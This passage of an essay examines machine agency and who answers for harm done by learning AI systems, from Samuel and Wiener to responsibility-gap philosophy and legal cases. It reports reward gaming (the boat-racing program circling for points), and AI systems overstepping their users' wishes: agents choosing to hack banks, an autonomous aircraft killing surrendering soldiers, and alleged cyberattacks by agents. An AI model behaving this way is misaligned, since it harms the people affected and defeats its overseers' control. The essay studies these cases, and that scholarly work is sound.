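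If this holds for every computer, the tool argument is strong, because the machine adds nothing to what its programmers decided. Alan Turing disagreed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he treated Lovelace's remark as one of several objections to the idea that machines could think. Some people took her to mean that a machine can never do anything new. Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work didn't just grow out of what a teacher taught them. Others took her to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

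Surprise is weak evidence, though, since the result of a long division can surprise the person who set it. Turing gives a better answer near the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The teacher might therefore get behaviour from it that nobody knew how to order, which would go beyond the limit Lovelace had described.

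### How Samuel's program learned to beat him

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a machine of roughly this kind to play checkers (draughts). He described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score, which was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* measures a feature of the board, such as how many pieces a side has or how freely they can move, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always pick the best move for itself and that its opponent would always pick the worst move for the program.

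Samuel tried two ways of making the program improve. In rote learning, it stored positions with their scores, so that when a position came up again, it could start from the earlier result and in effect look further ahead. In the second method, one copy of the program, called Alpha, played against another, called Beta. Alpha compared the score it gave a position at first sight with the score it got by looking ahead from there. If the first score was a poor forecast of the second, Alpha changed its weights to bring it closer. Beta kept its weights fixed during a game but adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. Alpha also dropped features that contributed little and tried others from Samuel's list of 38. Samuel kept one feature, the advantage in pieces, fixed to indicate which direction was better.

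Samuel reported that the program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours, to play a better game than the person who wrote it. Strong players could still beat it. He had given it only the rules, a sense of direction and an untidy list of features, many of which turned out to be useless, and he had not known how much weight most of them should have.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, considered such programs a warning. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and become dangerous as well as effective. The journal *Science* printed the article in May with a subtitle about "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

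1. A learning machine can develop strategies that its programmers did not foresee.
2. It works so fast that people may understand a strategy only after the machine has carried it out, even if they could understand it eventually.
3. People who cannot step in before the action is complete have to rely on the purpose they gave the machine.
4. So they had better be sure that this purpose is what they really want.

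Wiener compared people in this position to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes his description of a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, used the same story, along with Frankenstein's monster, to introduce the fear that inventions might overwhelm their makers.

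Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. If it seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but he held that a machine could not begin to do either until someone had told it how. He thought anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

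Samuel did not change his mind. He began the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962) by declaring that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called an earlier paper by Wiener level-headed but regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel's refutation is strong against anyone who thinks a checkers program wants to win, but Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The broom in his story is dangerous because it does exactly what the apprentice told it to and he can't stop it in time. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was arguing about whether people can correct the machine once it is running. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he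 said there was a danger, but that it was essentially one of "intellectual laziness" in people.

### What people put in

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in is true in one sense. The program, the starting weights and the games played determine the final weights, so a patient person could calculate them by hand. But in the same sense, someone who writes a ten-line program to print the digits of pi has put in the millionth digit, even though they have no control over it and may not know what it is.

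If putting something in means choosing it or at least knowing about it, Samuel's own program is a counterexample. He put in the objective, the features and the learning procedure, but the program developed its *policy*, the rule that picks a move in any given position, over thousands of moves of play. Samuel didn't know the right weights beforehand, and the program took ten hours of computer time to learn them.

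Samuel could still call the policy one of his subsidiary intentions, since he wanted to win and the policy was a way of winning. That description fits checkers because the rules define winning completely, and Samuel would have been happy with any legal move that led to it. It fits less well when the objective is only a stand-in for what people want. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for its score, which a player raises by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players, although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race.

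Clark and Amodei wanted the boat to race, so it would be odd to call the circling one of their intentions. But the program had no intention to defy them, and they had written the reward that produced the behaviour. It was a small version of Wiener's victory on points. The researchers had design control throughout and still got a result they did not want, although they could turn the program off and change the reward. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar problem with a more practical hypothetical example. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't mention most of the limits that a human employee would take for granted.

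In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado examined how ordinary people judge the causal roles of an AI system and its user. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen the method, they gave the user 51 and the AI about 80. The ratings were similar when the AI had also chosen the goal, with 48 for the user and 78 for the AI.

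These results suggest that people do not treat a machine's choice of means as just a subsidiary intention of its user. Participants' judgments depended heavily on the choice of means and hardly at all on who had chosen the goal. But in the stories where the user only asked for money, the request was innocent and the AI's method was a crime, so participants may have been reacting to the crime rather than to the AI's autonomy. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. Participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause, so they seem to have held people to a different standard even when the actions were the same. These ratings are evidence about how people think, and they can't settle whether a machine really is an agent.

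### Agents without minds, and two objections

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set out their definition of agency, which does not require a mind, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They think of a system as something that is in one state or another and moves between states according to rules. It is an agent if it has three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
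- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- **Adaptability:** what happens to the system can change the rules by which it changes state.

A postbox interacts with people who post letters but does nothing by itself. A swinging pendulum changes state by itself but does not adapt. Humans interact, change state by themselves and adapt. Whether many other things have all three properties depends on what the observer looks at, so Floridi and Sanders require people to first specify a *level of abstraction*, the set of features they will observe.

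Their example is MENACE, which the AI researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes in 1961 to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position, and the coloured beads inside it stand for possible moves. The operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a win, the operator adds beads of the colours that MENACE played, and after a loss removes them, so good moves become more likely. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, because the beads only change between games. Over a tournament, the same observer would see MENACE improve and could count it as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes and knows the rule for changing the beads sees a fixed procedure and nothing that adapts.

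Floridi and Sanders also call an agent a *moral agent* if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They give the example of search-and-rescue dogs, which do good without being responsible for it. People can likewise deal with a harmful artificial agent without blaming it, by repairing it, cutting it off from the network or deleting it. These remedies are sensible, but "moral agent" seems a misleading name for something that nobody can reasonably praise or blame.

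In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are not moral agents. She starts from the traditional account of action, in which a person's intention causes a bodily movement that affects someone who can benefit or suffer. A computer system can affect people, but it has no intention to act. Johnson still doesn't consider computers neutral, because designers build their intentions into them. A system is therefore ready to behave in certain ways when a user gives it an input, and designer, system and user produce the result together. She agrees with Samuel about where a machine's purposes come from, but disagrees with David Sarnoff's view that only the use of a machine is open to moral judgment. Her account fits the boat in the lagoon less well than it fits a system that does what its designers intended.

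In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should treat robots as property, a milder claim than the title suggests. She reasons that people own robots and determine what they do, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. If people treat a robot as a person, they may waste concern on it that other humans need, and its makers and owners may escape responsibility for what it does.

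Bryson's proposal is about how people should treat machines, so she can accept that a robot selects its own actions. But people can own a machine without being able to control it. IBM owned Samuel's program, and Samuel still lost to it at checkers. Wiener had raised a related difficulty in 1960, when he wrote that a slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Bryson could answer that people decide what robots to build and should not build ones they can't manage. That is good advice, but it assumes they will know in advance which ones they can't manage.

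Floridi and Sanders, Johnson, and Bryson disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. None of them thinks a machine can take over its makers' responsibility. It remains unclear, however, who should answer for harm that no maker could foresee, a problem philosophers call the *responsibility gap*.

### The intentional stance and a causal test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency by asking how people predict behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered a chess computer. An observer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), and someone who knew the program could predict it from what the program is designed to do (the design stance). With a good chess program, both methods take far too long, even for the programmer. A human opponent therefore takes the *intentional stance*, assuming that the computer wants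 to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a sensible move. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable in this way.

Dennett knew that the stance applies to almost anything. In *True Believers* (1981) he considered treating a lectern as if it wanted to stay where it is and believed that it was in the best place. This predicts only that the lectern will not move, which everyone already knew. But assuming that a chess program wants to win helps a player predict moves that they could not otherwise foresee.

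But the stance tests whether a description is useful to an observer, and a system may fit a description by accident. Someone could describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rock would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions began to have different effects, which is close to agency in the thin sense. It turns this definition into a series of experiments that people could in principle carry out.

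Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will start going left.

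The experimenter can also find out the mouse's goal. If the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that agents always respond in the best possible way, which is not true of real mice or software.

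A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

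*A chess program* that searches through possible moves does better. If the rules change so that knights move differently, someone can enter the new rule and the program will choose different moves without anyone rewriting its strategy. It won't adapt if nobody enters the rule, but the mouse also has to learn that the cheese has moved. A simple thermostat has nowhere to enter the fact that the heater now cools. A chess program that only applies a policy it learned earlier, with no search, is more like the thermostat. It would keep choosing moves suited to the old rules until training replaced its policy with a new one.

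A ranking algorithm can be an agent or not, depending on whether it is retrained. If people who used to click on angry headlines started closing the app when they saw one, a fixed formula would keep showing them these headlines. But if a company's software retrained the algorithm every night on the day's clicks, the headlines would soon disappear from the top of the feed. By the causal test, the algorithm together with its retraining is an agent.

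Kenton and colleagues apply this to a proposal for safer recommendations. Some researchers worried that a system rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views, because such people are easier to predict. They suggested rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that changing the real user's opinions would not increase its reward. But if developers build this model from the clicks of past users, it reflects how recommendations changed those users. If people responded differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would still adapt to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

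The thermostat and the retrained feed both adapt only together with the process that produces them, but the two processes differ in a way that matters for control. Engineers notice that something is wrong with the thermostat and decide what to do about it. The process behind the feed is mostly software, and it can change overnight what millions of people see without anyone at the company deciding on the change.

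### Whether agency in the thin sense comes too cheaply

Many people find it absurd to call any of these things agents. *Agency in Physics* (2020) mentions a sense of the word that covers any physical system that affects another, so the moon and every falling stone would be agents. In that sense, Harari's claim that AI is an agent would be true but would give nobody a reason to worry.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think it is a mistake to judge agency by behaviour alone. They divide systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems just react to an input. Class II systems also have memory, so earlier inputs affect the result, but they always combine inputs in the same way. Class III systems change how they combine inputs as a result of their own activity.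 Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. By this standard, Samuel's program could qualify while it was adjusting its weights, but a finished copy with fixed weights could not, even though it would play equally well.

This would exclude thermostats, but even their classification depends on how one describes them. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is engineers' name for on/off control. This is probably because many thermostats wait until the room is a degree or so too warm before they switch off, so their behavior depends partly on whether they were already on. An engineer who includes this dependence describes the thermostat as having a memory.

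Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a better definition of agency would not change this. They start with four conditions for an agent: it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to what it perceives. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these. When someone explores a dark room with a stick, an observer could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another sees only a fixed rule that gives different answers to different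 inputs. They call the set of these choices a *reference frame*, which is similar to Floridi and Sanders's level of abstraction.

Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. This seems too strong. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts. Once observers have chosen a frame, they can test whether a system adapts, and may find that it doesn't. But Abel and colleagues also go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They admit that they don't know how to choose among frames, and mention Dennett's idea that some are more useful for prediction. For questions about control, the useful frame often depends on who is asking. Someone who buys a thermostat needs to know what it will do on the wall, with no engineer there to adjust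 it. A government that regulates a social media company needs to know what the feed does together with its nightly retraining.

Another reply is that agency comes in degrees, so a thermostat could have a trace of it and a person a great deal. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal test and grade systems by how they choose actions, how they represent the results, and how they adapt. A thermostat only reacts to the current temperature. A self-driving car keeps track of its surroundings and represents how steering and braking will change its position. A robotic gripper can go further in one respect by changing its own settings after it drops something. Humans can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can abandon a whole way of thinking when it fails. These grades concern the freedom to choose the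 means to a given goal. Miehling and colleagues' definition of agency does not require the stronger ability to generate one's own goals.

### Four dimensions of agency

A single scale from thermostat to human could mislead, since a system may be far along in one respect and not in another. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality* describes a proposal by the philosopher Leonard Dung to give each system an "agency profile" instead, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, work out profiles of this kind. They grade a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

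- **Autonomy** is the ability to act without outside direction or control. At level 2, a person has to stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, the system does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it has no oversight at all.
- **Efficacy** is how much the system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters. A system gets a lower grade for working in a simulation than for working through people, and the highest grades are for acting directly on the physical world.
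- **Goal complexity** runs from pursuing one simple goal, through breaking a hard goal into many parts and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit.
- **Generality** is the range of different tasks that the system can do.

They tried this on four systems, including two language-model products that newer ones have since replaced:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
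|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but most of its grades are the lowest in the table because it can only play Go. A system can be very good at a task without being an agent to a high degree. The car has the most autonomy, but it can only drive. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a model's profile changes when developers connect it to new tools, such as a browser.

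Their definition of autonomy also affects the argument that people cannot count on controlling an agent. If autonomy means acting without outside control, people by definition have less control over a more autonomous system. But they mainly lose act-level control. A company that runs driverless cars gives up control of each turn of the wheel, but it can still monitor the cars remotely, decide which streets they may use and take the whole fleet off the road. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not want developers to aim for level 5 unless the system's abilities and its effects on the world are tightly limited, because at that level the people in charge would lose control altogether.

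None of the four dimensions measures speed, on which much of Wiener's argument depends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention speed only as a possible addition to their measure of efficacy. Two share-trading programs could therefore have identical profiles even if an employee has an hour to cancel one program's order and less than a second to cancel the other's.

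## Who answers for what a learning machine does, from 2004

If a trading program places a bad share order and an employee has less than a second to cancel it, it would be unfair to blame her. The people who wrote the program may not have foreseen the order, especially if the program kept learning after they sold it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that there can be nobody to fairly hold responsible for this kind of harm, and that such cases would become more common as learning machines spread into ordinary use.

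### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The maker tells buyers what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for using it on those terms. With a candle, everyone knows the terms without a manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. In each case, responsibility goes to the person who had control over that part of what happened. Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement:

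1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, in response to places and people its maker has never seen.
3. So its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Its user cannot do so either, because no manual can list what the machine will learn, and the machine may be too fast or too well informed for anyone to supervise.
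5. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm it does.

One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult it was to cross, and later avoids ground that looks similar. The vehicle could fall into a hole even though its operator on Earth gave no wrong command. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the vehicle was using data it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but could not have predicted this wait.

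Matthias considered such errors unavoidable, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that may turn out badly. He also thought programmers were losing control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any mistake in it, but one who trains a neural network can test it without being able to tell what it has learned by reading the many numerical weights that determine its behaviour. In genetic programming, software generates many candidate programs and recombines the most successful, so people may end up using code that nobody wrote.

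The argument depends heavily on how much a person has to foresee. A lift manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly, but Matthias says such statistics don't help, because they don't rule out a particular error. Courts usually require less foresight. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that in negligence a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. One of the cases they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The judges held that it was enough that anyone could foresee a child getting burned by a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

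By this standard, some of Matthias's examples leave no responsibility gap. He imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't foresee the galloping, but a company that sells a robot able to change how it walks can foresee that it may hit someone, and can limit its speed.

But suppose the manufacturer did limit the speed, tested the robot in family homes and warned parents, and the robot still hurt a child in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Then nobody is at fault, just as when a branch falls from a tree that looked healthy. Matthias accepts that society as a whole bears the loss in such accidents. So there is a gap in responsibility, but it is smaller than he suggests. It existed before machines could learn, although learning machines may well widen it.

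### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war, where it is much harder to accept that a death was nobody's fault. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misinterpreted its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

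The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. Sparrow thinks it is fair to hold the officer responsible when a weapon is merely unreliable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice.

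Sparrow argues that people can hold the machine itself morally responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it later proved innocent. An army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would then have to worry about the machines' deaths as well.

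Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks enemies deserve at least this much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He doesn't expect a rule that humans must approve every attack to last, because air combat may become too fast for people and an enemy can jam the radio link. Once one country had weapons that attacked without approval, others would have a strong incentive to copy it.

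Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers to explain how something can be independent but not responsible. Commanders do not fully control what children do in battle, and the children are too young to bear full responsibility for it. But the comparison also suggests a way to hold commanders responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had controlled what any particular child did. An officer who sends out a weapon that nobody can control could likewise be guilty of sending it at all. Sparrow could agree, since he thinks using such weapons is wrong. Still, nobody would have decided that the particular soldiers it killed should die, or be able to tell their families why they did.

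### Answering for the choice to deploy

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts later philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that they exist, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Kiener (2025) accepts that the best AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but thinks they create an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm.

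Someone could defend either view by pointing to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but nobody excuses him, because he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a hospital that uses a diagnostic program it can't predict has chosen to use it, and a company has chosen to sell it. Both can answer for those choices even if neither could have prevented a particular wrong diagnosis.

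This reply works well when the earlier choice was bad, but less well when it was reasonable. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in cell samples, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would more often alarm healthy people. That choice seems right, and it would be odd to blame them when a healthy patient gets a frightening result. But they can still explain to a patient why they made the choice and what they expected to happen, even if nobody is to blame.

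Matthias would object that people don't really have a choice about using such machines, since no simpler program can handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. That may be true of the Mars vehicle, but people do have a choice about the robot dog, and an office tower can use ordinary lifts if its tenants are willing to wait longer.

Some philosophers have suggested that a person of high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does. The families of the dead would then at least know whom to accuse, but this person would be answering for a decision that no human had made. Others welcome some gaps in responsibility, because some decisions are wrong in some way whatever one chooses, and a machine could spare people the guilt of making them. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be grateful to have a machine choose, though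 the family of the patient who died might not see it that way.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed, whereas the debate about gaps can make it seem that the main danger is that nobody will be. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had limited control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

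One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. No water came through the backup pipes because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted.

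The operators made the accident worse, but they had no direct reading of the water level, and the instrument they relied on was misleading. Elish also writes that the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. But less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the management and the design of the control room, but it too emphasised that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

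Elish expected the same to happen with self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was sitting at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber but later charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash without recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. They also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. She was at fault in a way that the operators at Three Mile Island were not, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber's engineers and managers had made her attention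 the last safeguard, and people find it very hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work.

A crumple zone can make a system look more controllable than it is. A company can point to a human who was supposed to be watching and claim that a person was in control, even if that person had poor information and only a few seconds to act.

### How people divide the blame

Elish's evidence consists of case studies. Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments test more systematically how people divide responsibility. In all five, participants rated each party on a 100-point scale for how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how far it could have foreseen the result.

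In the first experiment, 50 people read only the story in which the user asks for money and the AI chooses the hacking. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI could have foreseen the losses better than the user, by 68 to 38. In the second, when the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 for blame and the AI 47. Participants were evidently willing to blame a machine, which Sparrow thought made little sense, but they blamed it much less when it was following orders.

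Another experiment, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors, and the user then ordered the hacking. In the other, the company had not run the tests, and the user asked only for money but left the system unsupervised. Participants held the company strongly and about equally responsible in both versions. Adding the company lowered the user's scores compared with the earlier stories, especially for the user who had asked only for money, but hardly changed the AI's scores.

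The last experiment, with 160 participants, changed only the description of the AI. Participants read about a language model that made the plan and a separate software tool that carried it out. In the story where the user asked only for money, they rated the user 25 as a cause of the losses, the language model 69 and the tool 78. In the earlier experiment, which described the AI as a single system, participants had rated the user 51 for doing the same thing. Part of this difference may come from the participants themselves, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the later group was almost eight years older on average. But the drop is large, and it suggests that companies could influence whom people blame by how they describe their products.

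These results do not necessarily contradict Elish, even though the human in the story escaped blame as more parties appeared. None of the stories included someone whose job was to watch the machine, and participants learned exactly what each party had done. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the public relied on press coverage that drew heavily on statements from the plant's management and the authorities. The experiments fit the view that people will look beyond the nearest human if they know who else was involved.

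### Contracts and chatbots

Lawmakers and judges have mostly dealt with these cases without deciding whether a machine is an agent. In 1999 American legal experts drafted a model law on electronic transactions, which every state except New York has since adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. A hotel whose website sells a room overnight therefore can't turn the guest away on the grounds that no employee knew about the sale.

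In their official comments, the drafters described an electronic agent, despite its name, as the tool of the person who uses it, with no will of its own. But they also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if this happened. Calling the same program an agent in the statute and a tool in the comments therefore did not affect who was bound by the contract.

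Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to his grandmother's funeral in November 2022 and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website stated that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

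In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, but Rivers did not need to know, because the airline would have been just as responsible for wrong information on an ordinary web page.

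In an American case from the same year, the word "agent" referred to a company rather than its software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells programs that employers use to screen job applicants. He alleged that the software had discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability, and that employers had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it their task of rejecting candidates. She warned that treating decisions by software differently from decisions by people could gut anti-discrimination law. Neither ruling depends on a theory of what AI is, but both are limited, since one concerns a small claim and the other only let a lawsuit go ahead.

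### Autonomy as a defence

California's legislators went further with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's case. The law narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Matthias's lift manufacturer could not plead that the lift made its own decision, but it could still plead that nobody could have predicted that decision.

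A larger case may test how much care developers owe the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state of California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. These accusations concern decisions people at OpenAI made, so the state can pursue them without proving what the agents intended.

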